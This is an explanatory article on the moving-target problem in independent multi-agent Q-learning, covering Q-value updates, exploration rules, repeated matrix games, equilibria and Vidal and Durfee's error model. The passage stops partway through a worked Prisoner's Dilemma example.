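# The moving-target problem in independent multi-agent learning, and how parameter choices intensify it

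## Reinforcement learning, repeated games and independent learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs (the agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The simplest approach gives each agent an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm and lets it treat the others as part of the environment. This leads to the moving-target problem, in which a change in one agent's behaviour can change the right behaviour for the others and make what they learned earlier out of date. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, describe this problem as what distinguishes multi-agent learning from single-agent learning, where an agent only needs to find one fixed best strategy. The problem's severity depends partly on a few numbers that a programmer sets before learning starts, chiefly the learning rate, the discount factor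 and the temperature.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

A reinforcement learner takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The usual model of its environment is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a rule for the rewards, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action.

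The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to just under 1, sets how much less later rewards count than immediate ones. A reward that arrives s steps from now has weight γ^s. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. With γ = 0.95, the same stream is worth 20.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, stores a Q-value for every action in every state. The Q-value is the agent's running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action. In the games below there is only one state, so an agent has one Q-value per action. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it makes a single change:

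Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r + γ max Q − Q(a)]

Here max Q is the highest of the agent's current Q-values. The sum r + γ max Q is the new evidence about the value of action a. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of continuing with the action that currently looks best. The bracket is the gap between that evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that one update closes.

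Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, with Q-values of 4 and 5, and learns with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.8. The agent picks B and receives a reward of 5. The new evidence is 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9, which is 4 above the old estimate. Q(B) rises by a tenth of that gap, to 5.4. Q(A) stays at 4 because the agent did not try A. If the reward had been 1, the new evidence would have been 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, the same as the old estimate, and Q(B) would have stayed at 5.

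Some researchers set γ to 0 when there is only one state, since discounting the future may seem odd when the same situation always recurs. Others keep a nonzero γ, including Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. Their analysis of two simple learners is central to what is known about parameters and the moving-target problem. They follow a common interpretation of γ as the agent's belief about the probability that the game will continue for another step.

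### How an agent picks its actions

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could get stuck on a mediocre choice, because it would never gather evidence about the alternatives. It therefore has to explore, and most work on independent Q-learning uses one of two exploration rules.

Boltzmann choice makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. For the agent above, with Q-values of 4 and 5, the probability of picking B at T = 1 is exp(5)/(exp(4) + exp(5)), or about 0.73. It is about 0.97 at T = 0.3 and about 0.52 at T = 10. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the action with the highest Q-value approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, all actions become equally likely. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) calls these limits pure exploitation and pure exploration. Only the difference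 between Q-values matters, so an agent with values of 14 and 15 has the same choice probabilities as one with 4 and 5. Doubling every Q-value has the same effect as halving T, so whether a temperature counts as high depends on the size of the rewards.

The other rule, ε-greedy choice, takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the better-looking action gets probability 0.95 and the other 0.05. Those figures stay the same whether the Q-values differ by 1 or by a thousandth, and they swap places the moment the order of the Q-values reverses. Boltzmann choice, by contrast, shifts gradually as the gap closes. An ε-greedy agent can thus change its behaviour abruptly after a tiny change in its estimates, which is one reason why a result about one rule need not carry over to the other. (The terminology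 is no help here. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) uses "exploration rate" for T, while textbooks often use it for ε.)

### Two small games

In a matrix game, two players each pick an action once, without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives both rewards. In a repeated matrix game, the same two players play the same game many times. Researchers favour repeated matrix games for studying the moving-target problem because the table never changes, so any change in what an agent should do comes from the other agent.

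The first of the two standard examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Goll and colleagues use, the rewards are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, with 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

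The Q-values in the worked update come from this game, with A as cooperation and B as defection. Against an opponent that always defects, with γ = 0.8, defection earns 1 at every step and so has a long-run value of 5. Cooperating once and then defecting from the next step on is worth 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. An agent with Q-values of 4 for A and 5 for B has therefore learned the correct values against this opponent. The reward of 5 in the example is what the agent would receive if the opponent cooperated once.

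Matching Pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ:

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **First shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In a repeated game, a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Tit-for-Tat, for example, copies the opponent's last move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners that Goll and colleagues study have no such memory. Their policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one number, the probability of cooperating, and the only trace of the past is in their Q-values. They cannot threaten or reward each other as Tit-for-Tat does, so any cooperation among them needs another explanation.

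### Nash and quantal response equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit John Nash with proving in 1950 that every finite matrix game has at least one. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in which each player always shows one side of the coin, because the losing player would do better to switch. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Against an opponent that does this, every policy earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by deviating.

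Agents that explore with Boltzmann choice cannot reach the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly, because any temperature above 0 leaves some probability of cooperating. The quantal response equilibrium fits such agents better. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined it for players who choose better actions more often but make errors, and proved that one always exists. In the version relevant here, each agent applies Boltzmann choice, at its own temperature, to the average reward each action earns against the other agents.

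In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both agents cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, a difference of 1 + p. Under Boltzmann choice, each agent therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp((1 + p)/T)), which must equal p in equilibrium. At T = 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.227, as Goll and colleagues report. At T = 0.3 it is about 0.03, and at T = 10 about 0.46. As T goes to 0, the solution approaches the Nash equilibrium, in line with McKelvey and Palfrey's general result that quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish. In Matching Pennies, temperature doesn't change the equilibrium, because when both agents play half and half, heads and tails earn the same and Boltzmann choice keeps them at half and half for any T.

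When Q-learning has settled, so that no Q-value changes on average, each Q-value equals the average reward of its action plus γ max Q. The second term is the same for both actions, so it cancels in the difference between their Q-values, and Boltzmann choice depends only on that difference. The policies therefore form a quantal response equilibrium, and γ does not affect where it lies. This argument does not show that learning ever reaches such an equilibrium.

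### When Q-learning is certain to succeed

For a single agent there is a theorem. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-values converge with probability 1 to their correct values, those of the best possible policy, under these conditions:

- Rewards stay within some fixed bound, and γ is below 1.
- The agent stores its Q-values in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each action in each state. (With other ways of storing them, Q-learning may fail to converge correctly.)
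- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each action in each state, the learning rates over successive tries add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The environment is stationary, meaning that its rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time.

The condition on learning rates has two parts. The sum of the rates must be infinite so that the estimates can move as far as necessary from a bad starting value, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that random fluctuations die out. A learning rate of 1/k at the k-th try satisfies both parts. A constant rate fails the second, because the latest reward always has the same weight in the estimate, so the Q-values keep fluctuating around the correct ones. Albrecht and colleagues note that practitioners commonly use a constant rate anyway, because the schedules that satisfy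 the theorem can be slow.

Exploration is easy to ensure, because ε-greedy action selection with ε fixed above 0 and Boltzmann action selection with T fixed above 0 both give every action a positive probability of being chosen.

The agent has no control, however, over whether its environment is stationary. Watkins and Dayan include stationarity in their description of the task, where the mean reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, but not in the statement of their theorem. Their proof shows why it is necessary. They imagine a deck of cards that records each step of experience, with the newest card on top. Simulating an action starts with a search down from the top for a card that records the same action in the same state, followed by a toss of a coin whose probability of heads is that card's learning rate. On heads, the simulation replays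 the card's reward and continues from its next state with the cards beneath. On tails, it discards the card and searches on. Watkins and Dayan showed that the agent's Q-values are always exactly right for this card game, and that the game resembles the real environment more and more closely as the deck grows. The second result holds because all the cards are samples from the same environment. If the environment changes while the deck is growing, the older cards describe the old environment, and the card game has no fixed environment to converge to. Other learning agents change the environment in this way, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence when they are present.

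### Independent learners

An independent learner is an agent that runs a single-agent learning algorithm and treats all other agents as part of its environment. In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps its own Q-values and applies the update above to its own actions and rewards. The other agents' choices affect those rewards but are not inputs to the update.

The idea goes back at least to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), a conference paper that compared independent agents with cooperative ones. Tan simulated hunters that chased randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter used Q-learning with Boltzmann action selection, and independent hunters served as the benchmark for hunters that shared what they saw, their records of successful hunts, or their learned policies. When one hunter could catch a prey alone, sharing policies or records sped up learning but did not improve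 the final result. When a catch took two hunters, independent hunters tended to run straight at a prey and failed whenever they had picked different ones, and their performance kept fluctuating during training. Hunters that could sense each other started slowly but then did much better. According to Tan, the independent hunters failed because they "ignore each other". However, the number of states a hunter must learn about can grow exponentially with the number of agents it senses.

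Five years later, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier drew the now-standard distinction between independent learners and joint-action learners, whose Q-values cover combinations of everyone's actions. Joint-action learners must observe what the others do, and their tables grow quickly. Three agents with six actions each have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions, compared with six actions for each independent learner.

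That saving is one of the main reasons independent learning is still used. Albrecht and colleagues compared it with central Q-learning, in which a single learner picks the actions of all agents. In their task, two agents collect two items on an 11-by-11 grid, one of which takes both agents to lift. Each independent learner had six actions to try in every state, while the central learner had 36. The independent learners improved faster, and both methods reached the best possible joint behaviour. The result shows that independent learning can work even though no theorem guarantees it, but the task was small and cooperative and always began from the same position, so it is weak evidence about harder cases.

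The other reason is that an independent learner doesn't need the other agents' actions, their Q-values or a central computer to train it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that agents must learn this way if they learn directly in their environment, with no central training phase beforehand. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) recommends independent learning for sensor networks and other systems with little capacity for communication, but warns that learning can be unstable. Independent learning is also still commonly used as a baseline. Independent Q-learning is one of the two training regimes in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and one of the methods evaluated in *Coordination Matters* (2026).

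### Describing learning as motion

Several agents learning at once may never settle, so researchers use terms from dynamical systems to describe what else they can do. The state of the system is the full list of the agents' Q-values, which is four numbers for two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two probabilities of cooperating are not enough to define the state, because agents with Q-values of 4 and 5 have the same policy as agents with 14 and 15 but will respond differently to the next reward. Because agents pick their actions at random, their updates are random too. To see the underlying pattern, researchers often replace each update with its average, which gives a fixed rule for how the state changes from one step to the next. The path the state follows under this rule is called a trajectory.

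A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the one in which both agents cooperate with probability 0.227 at T = 1. It is *stable* if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it, and *unstable* if trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it can move away. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of behaviour that learning approaches and then repeats. *Chaos* is bounded, non-repeating motion in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially.

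The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A negative value means that they converge, and a positive value in a bounded system is the usual sign of chaos. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, the distance between two trajectories grows about 2.7-fold every ten steps, so a difference of one millionth in a starting Q-value would grow to about 1 after roughly 140 steps.

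## What the moving-target problem is

Vidal and Durfee formalized the moving-target problem in *The Moving Target Function Problem in Multi-Agent Learning* (1998). Their longer journal paper, *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents* (2003), sets out the mathematics in full and compares it with experiments. Their model is much simpler than Q-learning, but it shows how an agent can learn well and still be wrong much of the time.

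### Decision functions and target functions

In the model, all agents see the same state of the world at each step. They act simultaneously, receive their payoffs, and may then change their behaviour. The next state comes from a fixed probability distribution and does not depend on their actions.

An agent's *decision function* gives the action it takes in each state, so it is a policy with no randomness. Its *target function* gives the action it should take in each state, which in the 1998 paper means the action with the highest immediate payoff, ignoring future encounters. Working out the target function requires knowing the decision functions of all the other agents. The agent lacks this information and learns only from its payoffs.

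The agent's *error*, e, is the probability that its action differs from the target action, so e ranges from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong).

If no other agent is learning, the target function stays fixed, and the agent only has to bring its decision function closer to it. If the other agents are also learning, their decision functions change, and the target function can change with them. For example, in Matching Pennies, the first player should show heads as long as the second player shows heads. Once the second player learns to show tails, the first player should also show tails, and what it learned about heads is out of date.

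Vidal and Durfee used the phrase "moving target function problem" for the problem of predicting an agent's long-run error under these conditions. Later authors mostly use "moving-target problem" for the difficulty these conditions create.

### Where the term comes from

Before the phrase "moving target problem" was applied to agents, Fahlman and Lebiere (1990) used it in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* to explain why neural networks learned so slowly. A network's hidden units are the small computing elements between its input and its output. Each unit adjusts according to an error signal, but all the other units are adjusting at the same time, so the signal keeps changing.

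Fahlman and Lebiere described one common symptom as a herd effect. Suppose a network has to solve two tasks, A and B, and any unit could handle either. If A produces the larger error signal, all the units tend to work on A. Once they have solved it, B is the only remaining source of error, so they all move to B, and A becomes a problem again. The units usually divide between the two tasks eventually, but this can take a long time. Their remedy was to train one hidden unit at a time and then freeze its incoming connections. On a standard test problem, this took an average of 1,700 passes through the training data, compared with 8,000 for the best earlier result. The new method also differed in other ways, such as starting with a tiny network and adding units, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the target still.

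The hidden units in a network are all trained to reduce the same overall error, whereas each agent has its own rewards, which may conflict with those of other agents. A group of agents may therefore have no common goal to approach by trial and error.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites a magazine article, Tuyls and Weiss's *Multiagent Learning* (2012), to explain the moving-target problem for learning agents, but Vidal and Durfee had used nearly the same phrase in 1998. Many recent papers instead use the broader term "non-stationarity", which also covers environments that change over time for reasons unrelated to other learners.

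### How often a learner is wrong

Vidal and Durfee describe an agent's learning algorithm with three probabilities:

- The *change rate* c is the probability that the agent replaces a wrong action with some other action.
- The *learning rate* l is the probability that it replaces a wrong action with the right one.
- The *retention rate* r is the probability that it keeps a right action.

Since replacing a wrong action with the right one is a kind of change, l cannot exceed c. If there are only two actions, l equals c.

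The learning rate l is the probability that a round of learning turns a wrong action into the right one. It is different from α, also called the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to a Q-value. An agent with a small α may need many updates before its preferred action changes.

In these definitions, "right" means right according to the target function when the agent acted. The other agents are learning at the same time, so the target function may have changed by the next step. The probability that it changes is the *volatility*, v.

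Four cases then determine whether the agent will be wrong at the next step:

- If the agent was right and the target stays, the agent goes wrong only by forgetting, with probability 1 − r.
- If the agent was wrong and the target stays, it remains wrong with probability 1 − l.
- If the agent was right and the target moves, it will certainly be wrong if it keeps its action. If it changes, it can hit the new target only by luck.
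- If the agent was wrong and the target moves, learning the old target makes it certainly wrong. If it does anything else, it can be right only by luck.

To get a single equation from these cases, Vidal and Durfee made two assumptions. New targets and new wrong actions are equally likely to be any of the available alternatives, and whether the target moves has nothing to do with whether the agent was right. With n actions, the expected error at the next step, e′, is then

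e′ = 1 − r + v(nr − 1)/(n − 1) + e[r − l + v(n(l − r) + l − c)/(n − 1)]

This is the equation of a straight line, with the current error e as its input. In one of their examples there are 20 actions, the volatility is 0.2, c and r are both 1, and l is 0.3. The part before the bracket is 0.2. The bracket is 0.7 + 0.2 × (−14.7)/19, or about 0.545, so

e′ = 0.2 + 0.545e

An agent that starts with an error of 0.95 goes to 0.72, then 0.59, then 0.52, and settles at 0.44, where the equation returns the same value that it receives. This agent never forgets a right action, and it corrects three in ten of its wrong actions at every step. It still ends up wrong 44 percent of the time, because its target moves once every five steps on average. (A small algebraic slip in the published simplification affects the second decimal. The four cases as Vidal and Durfee state them give a final error of 0.45.)

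With a volatility of 0, the same agent's error follows e′ = 0.7e. It falls from 0.95 to 0.67, 0.47 and 0.33 in the first three steps, is below 0.03 after ten, and approaches 0.

A moving target raises the error most for an agent that is already accurate. In the example, volatility adds 0.2 to the error of an agent that is always right, but only about 0.05 to that of an agent that is wrong 95 percent of the time, because its error is already near the maximum. Learning reduces the error e by 0.3e, so the reduction shrinks as the error does. The error settles where these two effects cancel.

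However, error can persist even if the target never moves, so lasting error doesn't prove that the target is moving. If the volatility is 0 but the agent forgets, with r = 0.9 and l = 0.3, the equation becomes e′ = 0.1 + 0.6e, and the error settles at 0.25.

### Impact, and how volatility arises

So far the volatility has been a given number, but in a group of learners it depends on how much the other agents are changing. Vidal and Durfee define the *impact* of agent j on agent i as the probability that a change in j's decision function also changes i's target function. They assume that i's target function changes for no other reason.

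Agent j changes its action either because it was wrong and tries something else, or because it was right and forgets. The probability of a change is therefore c × e + (1 − r) × (1 − e), with j's own values for c, r and e. With two agents, i's volatility is this probability multiplied by j's impact on i. If j is wrong half the time, always changes a wrong action, never forgets and has an impact of 0.17, then i's volatility is 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085. With several other agents, the target stays still only if none of them moves it. Three agents like j would give a volatility of 1 − (1 − 0.085)³, or about 0.23. (This assumes that their changes never cancel each other out.)

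As long as j makes mistakes, it keeps changing its behaviour, which moves i's target and causes i to make mistakes. These may in turn move j's target. Vidal and Durfee calculated the final error for two agents with 20 actions, l = 0.2 and c = r = 1, for every combination of impacts from 0 to 1. The final error was near 0 if either impact was low, but rose fairly abruptly to large values as both impacts increased.

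In the equation, when the two impacts are equal, a small error shrinks at each step by a fraction l through learning and grows by a fraction equal to the impact, because the other agent's mistakes move the target. With l = 0.2, errors die out if the impact is below 0.2 and persist if it is above. The final error is about 0.38 at an impact of 0.3 and about 0.68 at 0.5. The same learning algorithm can therefore eliminate its errors or be left with large ones, depending on how strongly the agents affect each other.

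Agent i's final error depends more on i's impact on j than on j's impact on i, because if i's mistakes disturb j, j keeps changing and i has to keep adjusting. If i's mistakes hardly disturb j, then j will settle down and i's target will stop moving, even if each of j's changes matters a great deal to i.

### Two perfect learners that never succeed

In Vidal and Durfee's *matching game*, two agents each want to play the same action as the other, so each agent's target is the other's current action. Suppose one plays x and the other plays y. Both are perfect learners in the model's sense, with c, l and r all equal to 1, so each always replaces a wrong action with the one that was right at the last step. The first agent switches to y and the second to x, so they still don't match, and they keep swapping forever.

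If the second agent remains a perfect learner and the first has change rate c and never abandons a match, the expected error follows e′ = c × e. The error never falls when c = 1 and halves at every step when c = 0.5. When c = 0, the first agent stands still, the second joins it, and the problem is solved in one step. Deliberately keeping one agent still has become a remedy for the moving-target problem. The first agent's l does not appear in the formula because the second agent always leaves the action that the first learns to copy.

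The single equation given earlier does not apply to the matching game. It assumes that whether one agent is right is independent of whether the other is, but in this game both are right or both are wrong. Vidal and Durfee derived a separate equation for this case. They acknowledged that the simplified equation is misleading for such games because it predicts a very high final error for pairs of agents that may learn to match.

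### How well the model fits experiments

Vidal and Durfee tested the model on a simulated market with one buyer and two sellers. At every step, each seller named one of 20 prices, and the buyer chose the cheaper offer. The sellers did not know this rule and learned from their profits, which were 0 whenever they failed to sell. The first seller's α was always 0.1, while the second's was 0.1, 0.3 or a higher value. The first seller's average error over 100 runs started at 0.5. Depending on the second seller's α, this error either fell from the start or rose before falling. It ended very close to 0, as the price approached the sellers' costs.

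The model reproduced both patterns, but Vidal and Durfee had chosen some of its numbers to fit. They set r to 1 on the ground that a reinforcement learner with fixed payoffs, once it takes the right action, never changes its decision function to a different one. They estimated the impact at 0.17 by treating all 20 prices as equally likely. They had no way to calculate c and l from α, however, so they adjusted these by trial and error until the curves matched:

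| Rival's α | Fitted change rate c | Fitted learning rate l |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Highest value tested | 0.8 | 0.055 |

The fit shows that the equation can describe this market, but not that it could have predicted the outcome from the sellers' settings. According to the fitted values, raising the rival's α made it 160 times as likely to abandon a wrong price, but only 11 times as likely to replace it with the right one. Most of the extra changes were from one wrong price to another, and each could move the first seller's target.

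The second comparison used published data from Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who had studied how a population settles on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. In their simulation, 100 agents met in random pairs and tried to choose the same one of two actions. Shoham and Tennenholtz varied how long an agent waited between updates, from 0 to 200 steps, and counted how many of 4,000 trials had at least 95 percent of the agents following one convention after 1,600 steps. Longer delays led to fewer successes, which surprised them. The curve that Vidal and Durfee fitted to the data falls from about 3,800 successes to about 3,000.

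Vidal and Durfee set the impact to 1/99 because each agent meets only one of the 99 others at a time. They assumed that l was inversely proportional to the time between updates and chose the constant by trial. The resulting predictions were within 0.05 of the observed error, but that error only ranged from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the largest discrepancy was a quarter of the range. The agents with the longest delay also learned only about eight times in 1,600 steps, so much of their remaining error may have been there because they had not finished learning.

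Vidal and Durfee also reproduced the general shape of a learning curve that Claus and Boutilier had published for two agents in a matching game with two actions. As in the market, the real agents improved later than the model predicted. Vidal and Durfee attributed the delay to exploration, which the model leaves out. Claus and Boutilier's agents started at a temperature of 16, lowered it by 10% at every step, and were still at 3.29 after 15 steps.

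### What the model leaves out

The most practical limitation is that c, l, r and the impacts are often hard to determine. Vidal and Durfee offered a partial remedy for l. If an agent never forgets and its target is fixed, k steps multiply its error by (1 − l)^k, so knowing how many examples the agent needs gives a minimum value for l. For example, an agent that gets from an error of 0.95 to 0.05 within 50 examples must have an l of at least about 0.057. Such bounds are often very loose, and they don't connect l to α.

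The model also treats every action as either right or wrong, so a seller that misses the best price by one unit is as wrong as one that misses it by ten. If several actions are equally good, the modeller has to pick one and call the rest wrong. This makes no sense at the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, where heads and tails earn the same.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives a higher reward than cooperation whatever the other player does, so the target function never changes and both impacts are 0. According to the model, there is no moving target, and two agents that never forget should end up with no error. Yet independent Q-learners can oscillate in this game, for reasons that depend on how often they update each action.

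This is because a Q-learner has to learn values as well as a best action, and the values do depend on the opponent. With γ = 0.8, the correct Q-values for cooperation and defection are 4 and 5 against an opponent that always defects, and 23 and 25 against one that always cooperates. The resulting policy changes too. Under Boltzmann choice at T = 1, an agent with correct Q-values would cooperate with probability 0.27 against the defector and 0.12 against the cooperator.

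For Q-learners, the target has to include the Q-values and action probabilities that would be correct given the other agents' current behavior. Volatility is less informative for these targets because almost any change in an opponent's policy changes the correct Q-values slightly, so the size of the change matters more than whether one occurred. Vidal and Durfee planned to replace the classification of actions as right or wrong with a measure of how much each action is worth.

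### Problems that look similar

The definition suggests a test for whether a difficulty is an instance of the moving-target problem. If the agent's target would stay still once all the other agents stopped learning but kept their current policies, then their learning was moving it.

Changes from outside fail this test, because a rise in a seller's costs or wear in a robot's motor would change the right behaviour even if no one else were learning. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, list non-stationarity among the challenges of single-agent learning and distinguish it from the multi-agent version. An important difference is that other learners respond to what the agent has learned, whereas a wearing motor does not. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, points out that an agent's target does not move at random, because its movement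 follows from the way the others learn. This gave Vidal some hope that such systems could eventually be understood.

Random rewards are a separate difficulty. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, discuss a game in which one pair of actions has two equally likely rewards averaging 7. The average never changes, so an agent could learn it from enough samples while the other agent's policy stays fixed. If the other agent is changing its policy, more samples may only mix new evidence with outdated evidence.

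When an agent explores occasionally, other agents can mistake its unusual actions for a change of policy, even if its policy is fixed and the actions are only noise. If the other agents react too quickly to an exploratory action, they change their own policies, and the targets begin to move.

An independent learner cannot easily tell these causes apart because, as Matignon and colleagues note, it sees only that the result of its own action has changed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects and usually earns 1 may suddenly earn 5. Its opponent may have explored, or it may have started to learn cooperation. If the rewards were noisy, the 5 might have been caused by noise instead.

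Choosing among several equilibria is difficult even when no agent's policy is changing. Matignon and colleagues illustrate this with a cooperative game that has two equally good outcomes: both agents play a, or both play c. If one plays a and the other plays c, both do worse. Each agent may have correctly learned that a and c can each be part of a best outcome, but still not know which one its partner will pick. In the matching game the two problems occur together, because any match would do and each agent's attempt to match changes the other's best action.

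The word "target" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, it is the new evidence r + γ max Q, which changes as the agent learns because it contains the agent's own estimate of the future. For example, a single agent may face an opponent that always defects, with γ = 0.8 and both Q-values starting at 0. The first evidence for defection is 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. Once Q for defection reaches 4, the evidence is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. This target moves even though the correct value of defection is 5 throughout.

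Researchers often call this number the target when they train deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of a table of Q-values. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses both meanings of the word close together, with a section on "the moving target problem" between agents just before a formula for the "target" of each agent's own network. A group of deep Q-learners faces both kinds of movement, but only the kind caused by other agents would end if those agents stopped learning.

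### Borderline cases

If only one agent learns and the others keep fixed policies, the learner's effective environment is stationary, so it has no moving target. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent algorithms are then sufficient. This holds even if the other agents choose actions at random, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

A harder case is an opponent that reacts but does not learn, such as Tit-for-Tat, which copies the agent's last move. Its behaviour can change from round to round, but its rule for choosing stays the same. If the agent remembers its own last move and treats it as the state, the rewards and transitions are fixed, and ordinary Q-learning can handle them. Without that memory, the same action sometimes earns more and sometimes less, because the agent lacks information about a stationary environment and not because the target is moving.

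Targets can also move for a while and then stop. In Vidal and Durfee's market, each seller's best price changed as its rival learned, but both sellers eventually settled. The independent learners in Albrecht and colleagues' collection task also faced moving targets, and they converged to the best joint behaviour.

Vidal uses *fictitious play* to illustrate how much the outcome of learning depends on the game. Each agent counts how often the other has chosen each action, assumes these frequencies will continue, and picks its best response. If the agents ever play a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each would do worse by changing its action alone, they will play it forever, because each repetition strengthens the beliefs that led to it.

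Now suppose two agents want to choose different actions, A and B, and both begin with a count of 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Each expects the other to play B, so both play A. The count for A rises to 2, so each now expects A and both play B. They alternate forever and receive the worst possible payoff every time. In the long run, each agent plays A and B half the time each, which matches the probabilities in one of the game's Nash equilibria. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that the agents had learned to play the equilibrium.

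### Is anything really non-stationary?

The system as a whole is stationary. The game has a fixed table of rewards and each agent follows a fixed learning algorithm, so if the state includes every agent's Q-values, the same state always leads to the same probabilities for the next one. This is why researchers can study the system with the tools of dynamical systems.

However, an independent learner does not observe that whole state. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation earns 3p on average, where p is the other agent's current probability of cooperating. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as the other agent learns, the average reward for cooperating falls from 1.8 to 0.3. The agent has taken the same action in the same game and has no record of what changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the term "perspective environment" for the environment as one agent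 experiences it. The expected reward in an agent's perspective environment can change even while the underlying environment and the agent's own policy stay the same. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires each learner's perspective environment to be stationary, so a stationary joint system is not enough.

An agent could in principle recover a stationary environment, but *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) explains that each agent would need to maintain beliefs about the environment's state and the other agents' policies.

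In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an independent learner's state does not include the other agent's two Q-values. If the learner could see them, and the other agent was an ordinary Q-learner, it could add them to its state and would face fixed probabilities again. However, it would no longer be an independent learner, and it would have far more states to learn about. If the other agent did the same, the way each agent's policy depended on the other's estimates would keep changing, and the targets would move again.

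A fixed rule for the whole system also doesn't guarantee that the system will settle. In the matching game, the two perfect learners follow the same rule at every step but swap actions forever.

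## How unequal updating produces lag and oscillation

Two independent Q-learners can keep changing their policies in the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, even though the best action never changes. Goll and colleagues traced this oscillation to the fact that a Q-learning agent updates only the Q-value of the action it has just taken, so the Q-value of a rarely taken action can stay out of date for thousands of steps. A later journal article, *Explaining Metastable Cooperation in Independent Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Barfuss and Heitzig, 2026), presents the model.

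### A model that includes update frequency

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.1. Its Q-value for cooperation then has a 10% chance of changing at the next step and a 90% chance of staying the same, so the average change is a tenth of what one update would make. Goll and colleagues built their deterministic model by replacing every random update with its average:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α π(a) [r̄(a) + γ max Q − Q(a)]

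Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and r̄(a) is the average reward of that action against the other agent's current policy. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, r̄ is 3p for cooperation and 1 + 4p for defection. The factor π(a) gives each action its own effective learning rate, α π(a). With α = 0.01, an agent that defects 99% of the time learns about defection at a rate of 0.0099 and about cooperation at a rate of 0.0001.

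For two agents with two actions each, the model has four of these equations, one per Q-value. It leaves out chance, so it can't give the exact timing of a particular run. But at α = 0.01, it reproduced the paths and rough timescales that Goll and colleagues saw when they ran the actual algorithm.

### One cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the run that Goll and colleagues analyse most closely, both agents have α = 0.01, T = 1 and γ = 0.8. Agent 1 starts with both Q-values at 0 and so cooperates with probability 0.5. Agent 2 starts at −0.04 for cooperation and 0.04 for defection, so it cooperates with probability 0.48.

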